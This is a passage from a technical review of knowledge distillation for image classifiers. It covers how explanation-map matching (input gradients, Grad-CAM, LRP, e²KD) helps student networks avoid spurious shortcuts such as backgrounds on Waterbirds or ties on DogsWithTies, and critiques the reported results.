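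For each image, the method computes how the teacher's second-to-last layer changed between the two copies:

Δh = h_early − h_final

It treats the directions in which this difference is largest as shortcut directions. To find them, it averages ΔhΔhᵀ over a batch of images and takes the four leading eigenvectors. The student's loss adds two new terms to the usual label and distillation terms.

One is a contrastive loss. Let s, f and e be the activations of the student, the final teacher and the early teacher for the same image, all scaled to length 1. With a temperature τ of 0.07, the loss is

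L = −log [ exp(s·f/τ) / (exp(s·f/τ) + exp(s·e/τ) + Σ exp(s·f′/τ)) ]

where f′ stands for the final teacher's activations on other images. The loss falls as the student's activations become more similar to the final teacher's for that image and less similar to the others, including the early teacher's.

The other new term penalises a student whose activations point too far into the shortcut directions. The penalty is max(0, P − 0.1), where P is the length of the part of s that lies in those directions. The researchers prove that these are the right directions if the teacher's features divide into perpendicular shortcut and robust parts and the shortcut part changes more during training. The proof depends on both conditions, and a cue can appear early because it is easy to learn, without being spurious.

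The method also can't identify a shortcut that the teacher never stopped using. If a teacher uses the background equally at both stages, the background contributes nothing to Δh. The method would therefore be unsuitable for an ordinary Waterbirds teacher that still relies on the background at the end of training.

Raza and colleagues tested 13 combinations of teacher, student and dataset. Their method had higher ordinary accuracy than plain distillation in 12 of them, and the highest of all methods compared in 10. Its largest gain over plain distillation on CIFAR-100 was 1.3 points. On images with added noise, blur and other corruptions, it had the lowest error for three of the six pairs tested and did worse than plain distillation for one. The most compressed student's ordinary accuracy fell from 73.3% to 73.1%. The researchers suggest that such a small network may need the cues the method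 suppresses.

These results measure accuracy and general robustness, which do not show whether a student uses a particular shortcut. A test on pictures with altered textures comes closer to showing this. The student scored 49.1% on it, compared with 48.1% for a student trained with plain distillation, and both scored more than 30 points lower than they did on ordinary pictures.

The researchers also measured whether the student had moved away from Δh, the supposed shortcut direction. The average cosine between its activations and Δh was −0.36, compared with 0.00 after plain distillation. But any student that matches the final teacher's activations will tend to have a negative cosine, because Δh contains −h_final. If the early and final activations have equal length and a cosine of 0.74, a perfect copy of the final teacher also has a cosine of −0.36 with Δh, even without a loss term pushing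 it away from the early teacher. Plain distillation does not train the student to use the teacher's coordinates, so its cosine near zero is unsurprising. A student trained only to match the final teacher's activations would have been a better comparison.

The experiment meant to isolate the early teacher's effect is also inconclusive. The accuracies reported without the early teacher are identical to those of plain distillation, so the experiment seems to have removed both new terms at once. On one pair, accuracy ranged from 80.2% to 80.6% depending on which early copy the method used, a wider range than the method's 0.3-point advantage over plain distillation. The method needs access to the teacher's activations and a saved early copy. A developer who trains the teacher can save that copy without extra training, but it is often unavailable for a model obtained from someone else. Whether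 the early copy helps a student avoid shortcuts has not been tested on data where the shortcut is known, such as Waterbirds.

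## How does explanation matching work?

Explanation matching adds a term to the student's loss that penalizes differences between the student's attribution maps and the teacher's. This term helps most when the student could match the teacher's outputs using different features, for instance when the distillation data contain no conflict examples.

### The two-feature example with a gradient penalty

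In the linear example, the clean teacher outputs 2x, the spurious feature s always equals 3x, and a student that outputs ax + bs learns the weights (0.2, 0.6) from the teacher's outputs. The simplest attribution map is the input gradient, which is the derivative of the output with respect to each input feature. For a linear model, this is the list of weights. The teacher's gradient is (2, 0) and the student's is (0.2, 0.6), so their maps differ on every training example even though their outputs match.

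Suppose the student's loss also penalises the squared difference between the two gradients, with a weight of λ:

L = ½(a + 3b − 2)² + ½λ[(a − 2)² + b²]

For any λ above zero, only the weights (2, 0) make both terms zero, so gradient descent takes the student there from any starting point, without any conflict examples. When the spurious feature is reversed, the student outputs +2, as the teacher does.

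The smaller λ is, the longer this takes. The student quickly learns to match the outputs, and after that only the penalty moves weight from s to x. At λ = 1, output matching converges 11 times as fast as this shift in weight, and at λ = 0.01 about 1,000 times as fast. When conflict examples made up 5% of the data, the ratio was 56. A student with a weak penalty and a short training run will therefore stay close to (0.2, 0.6).

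The penalty also makes a student copy a shortcut just as exactly. If the teacher has the weights (0.2, 0.6), its student learns them too and outputs −1.6 on the reversed example. The choice between a clean and a shortcut-reliant teacher made no difference when students matched only outputs, but it determines what they learn under the gradient penalty. The penalty can even harm a student whose starting weights, such as (1, −1), would otherwise have let it classify the reversed example correctly.

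The penalty can replace conflict examples because it acts like input noise, which breaks the relation s = 3x. Srinivas and Fleuret derive the equivalence as follows. Let T and S be the teacher's and student's outputs, and let ξ be random noise with standard deviation σ in each input feature. On average over the noise,

E[(T(x + ξ) − S(x + ξ))²] = (T(x) − S(x))² + σ²‖∇T(x) − ∇S(x)‖² + terms of order σ⁴

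The penalty's weight λ corresponds to the noise variance σ², so noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is equivalent to a weight of only 0.01. In images, the noise changes each pixel independently and by a small amount. It does not replace one background with another, such as a lake with a forest, so matching gradients only indirectly constrains how the student responds to a new background.

### Early methods aimed at accuracy

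Researchers first matched maps to make small networks more accurate. *Paying More Attention to Attention* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) tested whether a student improves when it learns from its teacher which parts of an image matter. The paper's main method, attention transfer, sums the squared activations at each position of a layer and trains the student to match the resulting map. On CIFAR-10, this lowered a small network's error from 8.8% to 7.9%. Output distillation from the same teacher lowered it further, to 7.4%.

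In an experiment with one run per method, matching the teacher's input gradients lowered the student's error from 13.5% to 12.1%. Keeping the student's gradients small, without a teacher, lowered it to 12.5%. Most of the gain may therefore have come from making the network smoother and not from matching the features the teacher uses.

Srinivas and Fleuret found that matching gradients helped most when data were scarce. Adding the gradient term to labels and output matching raised accuracy from 27.0% to 33.4% with five CIFAR-100 images per class, but lowered it from 56.7% to 54.6% with all 500. Gradients add information when there are too few outputs to determine what the student learns. They could still help against shortcuts on the full dataset, because a larger dataset can contain the same spurious correlation as a small one.

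Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, used distillation partly to test their new attribution method. They added the squared distance between the student's and teacher's attribution maps to the label loss. On CIFAR-10, the error fell only from 6.78% to 6.74%, a difference of about four test images. On PASCAL VOC, whose larger photographs can contain several kinds of object, mean average precision rose from 0.31 to 0.42, compared with 0.34 for output distillation. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Shap-CAM*, repeated the CIFAR-10 test with another attribution method and got an error of 6.69%. None of these distillation experiments tested whether the student avoided a known shortcut.

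### Human masks in place of a teacher

Other work also used explanations to correct what a model relies on, but people supplied the target. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) penalised a model's input gradients on features that an expert had marked as irrelevant. For images, the annotation can be a mask that covers the background. In the two-feature example, an expert would mark s, and the loss would be ½(a + 3b − 2)² + ½λb². Its only minimum is again (2, 0), but someone must already know that s is spurious.

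A mask also works only when the spurious feature is separate from the object in the image. If every dog of one breed wears a red tie, a mask that keeps the dog will probably keep the tie. A mask only divides the image into relevant and irrelevant parts, while a teacher's explanation map contains graded scores for the whole image. If the teacher ignores ties, its map can have low scores on the tie and high scores on the dog's face.

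A teacher doesn't always remove the need for human knowledge. In *Good Teachers Explain*, Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024) tested their method on Waterbirds with teachers they had guided in earlier work to use the bird and ignore the background. Such guidance typically relies on human annotations, so the knowledge is supplied when the teacher is trained. The student's training then needs no masks, and one annotated dataset can serve many students.

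### Attribution methods

The attribution method determines which differences between student and teacher can affect the loss. In the table, f is the logit of the class being explained, xᵢ is an input value such as one colour channel of a pixel, and A_cij is the activation of channel c at position (i, j) of a layer.

| Method | Score | What the score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Activation attention | Σ_c (A_cij)² | Where activations are strong, whatever the class |
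| Grad-CAM | max(0, Σ_c w_c A_cij), where w_c is the average of ∂f/∂A_cij over all positions | Where a late layer's features raise the logit |
| Input gradient | ∂f/∂xᵢ | How strongly the logit responds to a small change in xᵢ |
| Gradient times input | xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ | How much xᵢ contributes to the logit, exactly so in a linear model |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | The logit, shared out backwards layer by layer | Which inputs count for the class and which count against it |
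| B-cos explanation | The row of W(x) for the class, where the network's logits equal W(x)x | The weights that the network applies to this particular input |

#### Maps from late layers

Researchers usually compute Grad-CAM maps, and often activation attention maps, from a network's last convolutional layer. These maps take little compute but are coarse. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, a ResNet's last layer is a 7 by 7 grid, so each score covers 32 by 32 pixels. The maps also have only one score per position, so they can't separate a digit's colour from its shape.

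Activation attention does not depend on the layers after the one that supplies the map, so a strong activation counts as important even if the later layers give it no weight or it lowers the class's score. Grad-CAM takes the later layers into account. In a ResNet, the last convolutional layer feeds an average over positions and then a linear classifier, so w_c is proportional to the classifier's weight for channel c. The map then shows how much each position adds to the logit, with negative contributions set to zero.

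Both methods assume that an activation mainly carries information from the same position in the image. *Explanation is All You Need in Distillation* (Bassi, Cavalli and Decherchi, 2024) calls this the feature alignment assumption. It usually holds in ordinary networks, but training a network on its own late-layer maps can break it. Each position in a late layer receives information from a wide area of the image, so the activations at the bird's position could encode the water around it. The map would then highlight the bird even though the network was using the background.

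#### Maps traced back to the input

The other four methods trace the output back through every layer to the input, so they do not need this assumption. They also score each colour channel of a pixel separately, so they can respond to colour as well as position.

The input gradient and gradient times input can rank features differently. For the student with weights (0.2, 0.6), the gradient for s is three times the gradient for x. At x = 1 and s = 3, gradient times input gives 0.2 for x and 1.8 for s, which are their contributions to the output of 2. But gradient times input is always zero when the input is zero, as with a black pixel, even if brightening that pixel would change the prediction.

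LRP starts with the logit of the chosen class and passes it backwards as "relevance". Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If unit i receives input aⱼ through weight wⱼᵢ, the rule is

Rⱼ = Σᵢ [wⱼᵢaⱼ / (zᵢ + ε · sign(zᵢ))] Rᵢ, with zᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼᵢaⱼ

Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a unit, so that z = 4, and the unit has a relevance of 2. With ε = 0, the inputs receive 1.5 and 0.5. A small positive ε makes the denominator larger and removes some of the relevance. At ε = 0.1, this unit loses about 2% of its relevance, but a unit with z = 0.1 loses half. Weakly activated units therefore add less noise to the map. In a network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs, LRP with ε = 0 gives the same map as gradient times input.

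B-cos explanations require a special architecture. A B-cos network computes its logits by multiplying the input by a matrix W(x) that depends on the input. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues use W(x) directly as the explanation map, so when they match B-cos maps, both teacher and student are B-cos networks.

### Explanation-enhanced distillation

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues call their method explanation-enhanced knowledge distillation, or e²KD. It adds one term to output distillation:

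L = T² · KL(p(T) ‖ q(T)) + λ[1 − cos(E_teacher, E_student)]

The first term is the usual distillation loss with temperature T. E is a network's explanation map for the class to which the teacher assigns the highest probability. The cosine is 1 when the two maps differ only in scale. The loss has no term for the true labels.

Each training step goes as follows:

1. The training program crops or flips an image at random and gives the same version to both networks.
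2. It takes the teacher's top class and computes both networks' maps for that class, using Grad-CAM for standard networks and W(x) for B-cos networks.
3. It adds the two loss terms and updates only the student's weights.

In the two-feature example, the two terms together determine a and b. The cosine between (2, 0) and (0.2, 0.6) is 0.32, so the second term starts at 0.68. It reaches zero only when b = 0 and a is positive, but a can then be any positive number. The output term requires a + 3b = 2, so when b = 0 the solution is (2, 0).

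Parchami-Araghi and colleagues chose λ from values between 1 and 15 for live maps, depending on the experiment, and a temperature of 1 or 5. For Waterbirds, they chose each network's saved version by its accuracy on validation images that included birds on misleading backgrounds, so this choice also depended on knowing the shortcut.

Their experiments also show how much the choice of output loss matters. CAT-KD, an earlier method, matches similar maps but shrinks them to 2 by 2 and trains on true labels. With 50 ImageNet images per class, it reached 32.2% accuracy. Using full 7-by-7 maps and adjusting the weight of the map term to suit raised this to 35.0%. Replacing the labels with the teacher's probabilities, and comparing maps only for the teacher's top class, raised it to 53.1%, compared with 49.8% for output distillation alone. Most of e²KD's advantage over CAT-KD in this test therefore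 came from that last step, which made two changes at once.

#### Precomputed maps

Running the teacher at every training step takes a lot of computation, so e²KD can also use "frozen" maps. The researchers compute the teacher's outputs and map once for each original image and save them. When they crop or flip the image, they crop or flip the map in the same way. This only approximates the map the teacher would produce for the altered image, because removing part of a scene can change how a network uses the rest. On ImageNet with 50 images per class, frozen maps raised the student's accuracy by 5.3 points, compared with 8.1 points for maps computed at each step.

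Training on frozen maps can also make the student's maps follow image shifts more closely than the teacher's do. If a crop shifts the bird ten pixels to the left, the frozen map shifts by exactly the same amount, while a real network's map doesn't follow small shifts exactly. Vision transformers trained on frozen maps produced maps that moved almost perfectly with the image, more consistently than those of their convolutional teacher.

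### Training on explanations alone

Bassi and colleagues go further and remove the output loss in most of their experiments, so the student learns to classify by matching the teacher's maps, mainly LRP maps. This is possible because LRP divides the logit among the inputs. The scores add up to roughly the logit, with the bias terms and ε absorbing the difference, so a student that reproduces the teacher's map also comes close to reproducing its logit. In these experiments, they also copy the teacher's last layer into the student and freeze it, so the student trains only its earlier layers.

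#### Choosing the class

For each image, the method chooses one class and computes both maps for it. Half the time, it chooses the class with the teacher's highest logit, and otherwise it chooses one of the other classes at random. This trains the student to match the teacher's explanations for rejected classes as well as for the predicted one. The method also varies ε at random between images, using the same value for teacher and student.

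#### Comparing the maps

The distance between the teacher's map g_T and the student's map g_S is

d = ‖g_T − g_S‖₁ / √(‖g_T‖₁ · ‖g_S‖₁)

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. Unlike the cosine, this distance depends on the relative size of the maps. If the student's map has the right pattern but is twice or half as strong as the teacher's, d is 0.71 in both cases. As the student's map shrinks towards zero, d grows without limit, so the student can't reduce its loss by producing an almost empty map.

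Maps at full resolution are noisy, so the method also compares coarser copies. It averages each map over blocks of 2 by 2 pixels, then 4 by 4 and so on, until the map is about 8 by 8, and takes the mean of d over all sizes. For an image of 64 by 64 pixels, this gives four comparisons, at widths of 64, 32, 16 and 8. If the student's map highlights the right object but is shifted a pixel or two from the teacher's, the full-size maps may hardly overlap while the coarse ones agree. The coarse maps therefore give the student an easier target early in training.

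#### Giving the teacher a cleaner image

The method needs a clean teacher. When none exists for the original images, Bassi and colleagues train one on copies whose backgrounds they have replaced with random noise. During distillation, the teacher receives the altered copy and the student receives the original. The teacher's map can't depend on the original background, so a student that matches it learns to ignore the background too. The objects must be in the same place in both images because the loss compares the maps position by position. Replacing the backgrounds requires masks, which a segmentation model can sometimes supply. After training, the student works on ordinary images without masks.

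#### Why not add the two losses?

e²KD adds an output loss to the map loss. This would help training, since a complex teacher's maps are harder to match than its outputs. But Bassi and colleagues object to combining the two losses because a student can reduce the output loss by using the shortcut. The losses would then push the same weights in different directions.

In the two-feature example, they don't compete, because the student can bring both to zero. They do compete if the student is too limited to copy the teacher fully. Suppose its weight on the intended feature can't exceed 1. To match the outputs, it then needs b = 1/3, but to match the gradient as closely as possible it needs b = 0. With the summed loss from before, the best compromise is b = 3/(9 + λ):

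| λ | Weight on s | Output at x = +1, s = +3 | Output at x = +1, s = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

The teacher outputs +2 in both cases. A developer who chose λ by how well the student matched the teacher on ordinary validation data would choose 0, the value at which the student relies most on the shortcut. Choosing a better value requires conflict examples, which the method is meant to make unnecessary.

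To keep the two losses from competing directly for the same weights, Bassi and colleagues apply them to different layers in their hardest case. The teacher was CLIP, a large model trained on images with captions, and the student was a ResNet-18 with random starting weights. The output loss trained only the student's last layer, and the map loss trained all the others. If the last layer starts to use the shortcut, the student's map moves away from the teacher's, and the map loss can then train the earlier layers to stop passing that information on. The student may still use the shortcut, because the earlier layers may fail to match the maps, and the last layer will use whatever they provide.

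### What second-order gradients cost

Matching input gradients requires differentiating twice. The first backward pass runs from the student's output f to its input x and gives the student's gradient map. The second differentiates the difference between this map and the teacher's with respect to the student's weights W, which requires the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂W∂x. The teacher's map needs only the first backward pass, because the teacher's weights don't change.

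Zagoruyko and Komodakis estimate that the second backward pass takes about as much computation as the first, so each step is slower but still practical. Computing maps for every class would take much more. With 1,000 classes and images of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, the full Jacobian contains about 150 million numbers per image. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore compute the map for only one output, as the two procedures above do.

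Activation attention needs only a forward pass, so it avoids the second derivative. Grad-CAM nearly avoids it in a ResNet, because Grad-CAM's weights there are proportional to those of the linear classifier.

A harder problem is that the map loss may not fall. Srinivas and Fleuret tried to match output gradients in deep networks while transferring knowledge from ImageNet to another dataset, but the loss didn't decrease at all. They suspect that the second-order signal fades as it passes through many layers. They then matched the gradients of attention maps at different depths. The gradient loss fell by 26% during training for the shallowest layers they tried, but by only 1% for the deepest. This difficulty may also partly explain why Jacobian matching had small effects in Wu and colleagues' image experiments.

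Training was unstable when Bassi and colleagues matched the input gradient or gradient times input, so they had to use lower learning rates. LRP trained more reliably but still took a long time. Matching LRP explanations for 20,000 passes over a set of only 160 photographs of dogs took about 70 hours on one consumer graphics card. An ordinary network trained on the labels had 200 passes, but students trained by other kinds of distillation also had 20,000, so the long training was not specific to explanation matching.

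## What has explanation matching achieved on data with shortcuts?

Parchami-Araghi et al. and Bassi et al. each tested explanation matching on images in which the spurious feature agreed with the label in every training example. In their main comparisons, students that matched their teacher's explanation maps scored 2 to 17 points higher than students trained by output distillation on test images where the feature conflicted with the label. But two older methods did about as well as e²KD, and Bassi et al.'s results varied greatly with the kind of map.

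### Waterbirds without conflict examples

The usual Waterbirds training set contains 240 conflict examples. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used Waterbirds-100, a version with none, so every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird is on land.

Their teachers were ResNet-50s from earlier work by some of the same researchers. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) trained networks using boxes drawn around the objects. Its Energy loss falls as more of a network's positive attribution lies inside the box. Although the boxes also contain some background, networks trained this way focused on the object. In one example, an unguided network classified a waterbird on land as a landbird with 97% confidence.

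The guidance only partly worked on Waterbirds-100. The standard teacher scored 99.0% on birds with their usual background but 61.2% on conflict examples, and the B-cos teacher scored 98.8% and 55.1%. A network that used only the bird should do about equally well on both, so these teachers still relied partly on the background. A student that copied the standard teacher perfectly would also get only 61.2% of conflict examples right.

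The student was a ResNet-18. The table gives its accuracy on conflict examples, then its agreement with the teacher on the same images, both in per cent. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues first trained for 700 passes over the data, then added mixup, which blends pairs of training images, and finally trained five times as long with mixup. The figures come from their conference paper.

| Method | 700 passes | With mixup | Mixup, five times as long |
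|---|---|---|---|
| Output distillation | 31.1, 61.8 | 29.4, 62.6 | 37.9, 69.2 |
| e²KD (outputs and Grad-CAM maps) | 36.8, 69.1 | 42.4, 74.6 | 47.7, 80.2 |
| Attention transfer | 37.6, 68.6 | 36.2, 69.8 | 47.5, 74.6 |
| ReviewKD (feature distillation) | 35.9, 70.1 | 41.8, 71.3 | 49.3, 79.5 |
| CAT-KD (class maps of 2 by 2) | 27.3, 60.0 | 26.1, 60.8 | 31.3, 65.6 |

Adding the maps to output distillation raised accuracy on conflict examples by 5.7, 13.0 and 9.8 points. On birds with their usual background, it raised accuracy by less than 2 points, and every method scored at least 95%, so an ordinary test would have shown little difference between these students. Accuracy on conflict examples also rose for other student architectures. ConvNeXt, EfficientNet, MobileNet and ShuffleNet students, each trained for 700 passes with the same teacher, scored between 20.5% and 27.5% with outputs alone,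 and adding the maps raised their accuracy by 10 to 14 points.

B-cos students also improved in every setting, and more on conflict examples than on ordinary ones.

Even so, no student reached 50% on conflict examples. With two classes, guessing would have done better, so the background still determined most of these students' answers. The figures also indicate where the maps helped. If A_T and A_S are the teacher's and student's accuracies, then the share of images that both get right is

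both right = (agreement + A_T + A_S − 1) / 2

After the longest training, this share was 34% for output distillation and 45% for e²KD. The teacher was right on 61.2% of the images. The output-distillation student was right on 56% of those images, and the e²KD student on 73%. Both students repeated at least 90% of the teacher's mistakes. The maps helped the student follow its teacher where the teacher relied on the bird, but they couldn't correct the cases where the teacher relied on the background.

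#### Older methods did about as well

Attention transfer and ReviewKD match information from inside the network and don't use the gradient of the class score. Attention transfer was slightly more accurate than e²KD after 700 passes, and ReviewKD was more accurate than e²KD after the longest training. e²KD had higher agreement than both in the two settings with mixup, but its lead over ReviewKD after the longest training was only 0.7 points.

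The older methods also trained on true labels, whereas e²KD trained on the teacher's probabilities. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiments, the loss term for true labels lowered worst-group accuracy considerably, so attention transfer might have done even better with the teacher's outputs in place of labels. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues' comparison supports matching more than outputs, but it doesn't show that the extra target must be an explanation of the predicted class. CAT-KD, which matches maps for classes, did worst of the five, though its maps are very coarse and it also trained on labels.

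The search for settings favoured e²KD over output distillation, because the researchers tried eight settings for e²KD and only two for output distillation. Their validation images included conflict examples, so trying more settings gave more chances of finding one that happened to resist the shortcut. This is unlikely to account for gains of 10 points or more across several architectures, but it could have enlarged them.

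The experiment also did not run e²KD with an ordinary ResNet-50 teacher, trained without guidance, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the teacher's attention to birds. Matching maps may make a student smoother or slow its learning whatever the maps contain. In Zagoruyko and Komodakis's experiment, keeping gradients small without a teacher gave most of the gain that matching them did.

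#### Two teachers with different maps

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared two teachers on PASCAL VOC, although not to test a known shortcut. Both were B-cos ResNet-50s guided with bounding boxes, and they had almost identical F1 scores of 72.5 and 72.8. One learned to concentrate its attribution inside the box, and the other to cover the box evenly. The researchers distilled each teacher into a B-cos ResNet-18, then measured the share of positive attribution inside the box and the overlap between the highlighted area and the box.

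| Measure of the student's maps (%) | Method | Student of the concentrated teacher | Student of the covering teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution inside the box | Output distillation | 60.1 | 58.9 |
| Attribution inside the box | e²KD | 71.1 | 60.3 |
| Overlap with the box | Output distillation | 31.6 | 35.7 |
| Overlap with the box | e²KD | 24.8 | 45.7 |

The concentrated teacher's overlap was only 21.3%. e²KD lowered its student's overlap from 31.6% to 24.8%, so the student moved toward its teacher even though this measure would count low overlap as a defect. When students matched only the teacher's outputs, switching teachers changed their maps by 1 to 4 points. With e²KD, it changed them by 11 to 21 points. This is good evidence that the loss passes on a particular teacher's maps. It is weaker evidence about what the students rely on, because the loss trains the maps directly and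 a map can change without a matching change in the decision rule. The students' F1 scores did rise, by 7.5 points with the concentrated teacher and 2.1 points with the other.

Matching maps also transferred habits between different architectures, which output distillation hardly did in Ojha and colleagues' experiments. A vision transformer cuts the image into 16-by-16-pixel patches, so its maps change when the image shifts by a few pixels and return to nearly the same pattern after a shift of 16. A transformer student trained only on a convolutional teacher's outputs kept this cycle. With e²KD, its maps followed the teacher's 4-pixel cycle instead, and its ImageNet accuracy rose from 64.8% to 66.3%. Here too, the researchers measured the change in habit through the maps.

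### The gain on ImageNet disappears with more data

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues' ImageNet experiments show when explanation maps help a student learn more than it can from the teacher's outputs alone, although ImageNet has no planted shortcut. They distilled a ResNet-34 into a ResNet-18 with different amounts of data. Each cell gives the student's accuracy and its agreement with the teacher, both in per cent.

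| Images per class | Labels alone | Output distillation | e²KD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23.3, 24.8 | 49.8, 55.5 | 54.9, 61.7 |
| 200 | 47.0, 50.2 | 63.1, 71.9 | 64.1, 73.2 |
| All | 69.8, 76.8 | 71.8, 81.2 | 71.8, 81.6 |

The maps raised accuracy by 5.1 points with 50 images per class, about 4% of the data, but didn't raise it with all the images. For B-cos networks, the gain also shrank as the number of images grew, from 8.6 points to 2.3 and then 0.3. With 50 images per class, however, CAT-KD reached 53.1% on these networks, compared with 43.9% for e²KD.

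Matching explanation maps also helped when the distillation images had little to do with the task. When an ImageNet teacher was distilled using only SUN397, a collection of photographs of places, e²KD raised the student's ImageNet accuracy from 14.9% to 19.8%. In the reverse setup, with a teacher trained to recognize places and images from ImageNet, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 54.9%.

Maps may still be needed where there is a shortcut, despite the full-data result, because additional images can repeat the same correlation. On Waterbirds-100, e²KD still added almost 10 points after the longest training.

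### Three datasets with a shortcut in every training image

Bassi and colleagues made their task harder in one respect by selecting distillation settings on validation images that all contained the shortcut, so they couldn't use conflict examples to pick a student that happened to avoid it. Each of their datasets has three tests: an ordinary test, where the shortcut is the same as in training; a shortcut-free test, where it gives no information about the class; and a reversed test, where it points to a wrong class.

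Unlike Arjovsky and colleagues' version, their Coloured MNIST treats all ten digits as separate classes, and each digit always has its own colour in training. The teacher was a ResNet-34 trained on randomly coloured digits, and the student was a ResNet-18. The shortcut-free test uses colours absent from the training data, and the reversed test gives each digit a colour that belonged to a different digit in training.

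COCO-on-Places consists of nine kinds of objects cut from photographs and pasted onto scenes, with the type of scene tied to the kind of object. Teacher and student were both DenseNet-121s, the largest student network in these experiments. The student trained on 7,200 images of 64 by 64 pixels, with the misleading scenes left in. The teacher received only copies in which noise replaced the scene. On the original images, the teacher's accuracy fell from about 70% to about 15%, so it was usable only with a step that removes the background first.

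DogsWithTies consists of photographs of two dog breeds with ties added. In the training data, every Tibetan mastiff has a red necktie and every Pekingese has a purple bow tie. The teacher was CLIP, which classified the dogs without having trained on these photographs, and the student was a ResNet-18 trained on only 160 images. The shortcut-free test has no ties, and the reversed test swaps the ties between the breeds.

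The table gives percentage accuracy on the ordinary, shortcut-free and reversed tests, in that order. A dash marks methods the researchers considered unsuitable for a colour shortcut.

| Training | Coloured MNIST | COCO-on-Places | DogsWithTies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 100, 16.9, 0.2 | 73.4, 20.6, 9.8 | 92.1, 78.2, 62.4 |
| Output distillation | 100, 92.6, 87.3 | 84.7, 60.7, 52.4 | 86.1, 80.2, 75.2 |
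| Feature distillation | 99.9, 92.1, 85.1 | 80.3, 68.1, 65.2 | 51.5, 51.5, 53.5 |
| Activation attention | – | 83.1, 62.3, 57.4 | 82.2, 80.2, 78.2 |
| Grad-CAM | – | 66.7, 29.6, 23.8 | 70.3, 69.3, 66.3 |
| Input gradient | 98.2, 95.6, 87.7 | 28.1, 17.7, 16.4 | 68.3, 64.4, 72.3 |
| Gradient times input | 98.7, 97.4, 94.4 | 24.7, 17.1, 14.9 | 70.3, 67.3, 67.3 |
| LRP | 99.2, 98.2, 98.3 | 73.6, 71.0, 69.2 | 79.2, 81.2, 77.2 |
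| Teacher | 98.6, 98.7, 98.7 | 71.4, 71.4, 71.4 | 96.0, 96.0, 96.0 |

#### What the outputs alone achieved

Training on a clean teacher's outputs removed much of the shortcut without any explanation maps. On Coloured MNIST, it raised accuracy on the reversed test from 0.2% to 87.3%, closing 88% of the gap between a network trained on labels and the teacher. It closed 69% of the gap on COCO-on-Places and 38% on DogsWithTies. The training data contained no conflict examples, so this benefit probably came from differences in the teacher's scores within each class.

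The COCO-on-Places student still relied on the background. It scored 84.7% on the ordinary test, 13 points above its teacher, but fell 19 points below its teacher on the reversed test. It most likely gained the extra accuracy on the ordinary test by using the familiar scenes, which the teacher never saw. A developer with only the ordinary test would have preferred this student to the LRP student, which scored 73.6% on that test and 69.2% on the reversed one.

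Output distillation was also sensitive to the learning rate. When Bassi and colleagues lowered it from 0.01 to 0.001 on Coloured MNIST, the difference between the student's ordinary and reversed accuracies grew from 12.7 to 37.5 points. For feature distillation it grew from 14.8 to 40 points, while for LRP matching it stayed at about 1 point. In the two-feature example, a student that stops training too early relies more on the spurious feature, and lowering the learning rate without adding passes through the data may have had the same effect here. Both learning rates probably look equally good on ordinary validation data, so the stability of LRP matching may matter as much to a developer as its higher accuracy.

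These results look more favourable to output distillation than those in *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, where two of three students fell close to chance when every training image had a digit in the corner. One difference is that Bassi and colleagues' COCO-on-Places students started from the teacher's weights, so they already had features for recognising the object and only needed to learn to ignore the scene. Handwritten digits may also be easy enough to recognise that a student can learn to use their shape despite the colour shortcut. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

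#### Which maps worked

LRP matching gave the highest accuracy on the shortcut-free and reversed tests for Coloured MNIST and COCO-on-Places. On the reversed tests, it beat output distillation by 11.0 and 16.8 points respectively, and its students came within 2.2 points of their teachers. Feature distillation, which matches activations, was only 4.0 points behind LRP matching on COCO-on-Places. That gap is 36 of the 900 test images, a little less than twice the standard error if the two accuracies are treated as independent, and the published table gives no variation between runs. The evidence for LRP matching over feature distillation is therefore strongest on Coloured MNIST, where the lead was 13.2 points on 10,000 test images.

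Matching input gradients was no better than output distillation on the reversed digits. On the larger DenseNet, the student got 28.1% even on the ordinary test, where a student trained on labels alone got 73.4%, so it hadn't learned the task, with or without the shortcut. Gradient times input did well on the digits but failed on the DenseNet in the same way. The researchers attribute this to noise in the gradients, which they say increases with network size. Whether LRP would stay stable in networks much larger than a DenseNet-121 is an open question.

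The Grad-CAM result is harder to reconcile with e²KD, which uses Grad-CAM in standard networks. The Grad-CAM student learned COCO-on-Places reasonably well, at 66.7%, but scored only 23.8% on the reversed test, less than half the score of output distillation. One explanation is that Bassi and colleagues matched the maps instead of the outputs, while Parchami-Araghi and colleagues matched both. Without an output loss, the student may have learned to highlight the object while still classifying by the scene, a weakness of late-layer maps that Bassi and colleagues warn about. If so, Grad-CAM is useful mainly as a supplement to output distillation.

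#### How much DogsWithTies can show

The DogsWithTies test set has 49 Pekingese and 52 mastiffs, so each photograph changes accuracy by about one percentage point. On the reversed test, activation attention got 79 dogs right, LRP 78 and output distillation 76. An accuracy near 77% on 101 images has a standard error of about 4 points, so these differences are too small to distinguish the three methods. On the ordinary test, the attention student got three more dogs right than the LRP student. Feature distillation scored 51.5%, the same as a network that always answered "mastiff".

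The experiment suggests that CLIP helped. The network trained on labels alone got 63 reversed dogs right, 15 fewer than the LRP student. But all the students remained far below CLIP's 96%, and the LRP student scored 13 points lower on the ordinary test than the network trained on labels alone. The LRP student's last layer was also trained on CLIP's outputs, so the experiment did not test explanations alone.

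They started the student from random weights because a network pre-trained on ImageNet already attends to the dogs, which would have weakened the shortcut. Most developers with 160 photographs would start from such a network. For them, ordinary pre-training might reduce the student's reliance on the ties with less computation than 20,000 passes of explanation matching.

#### Comparisons with methods that have no teacher

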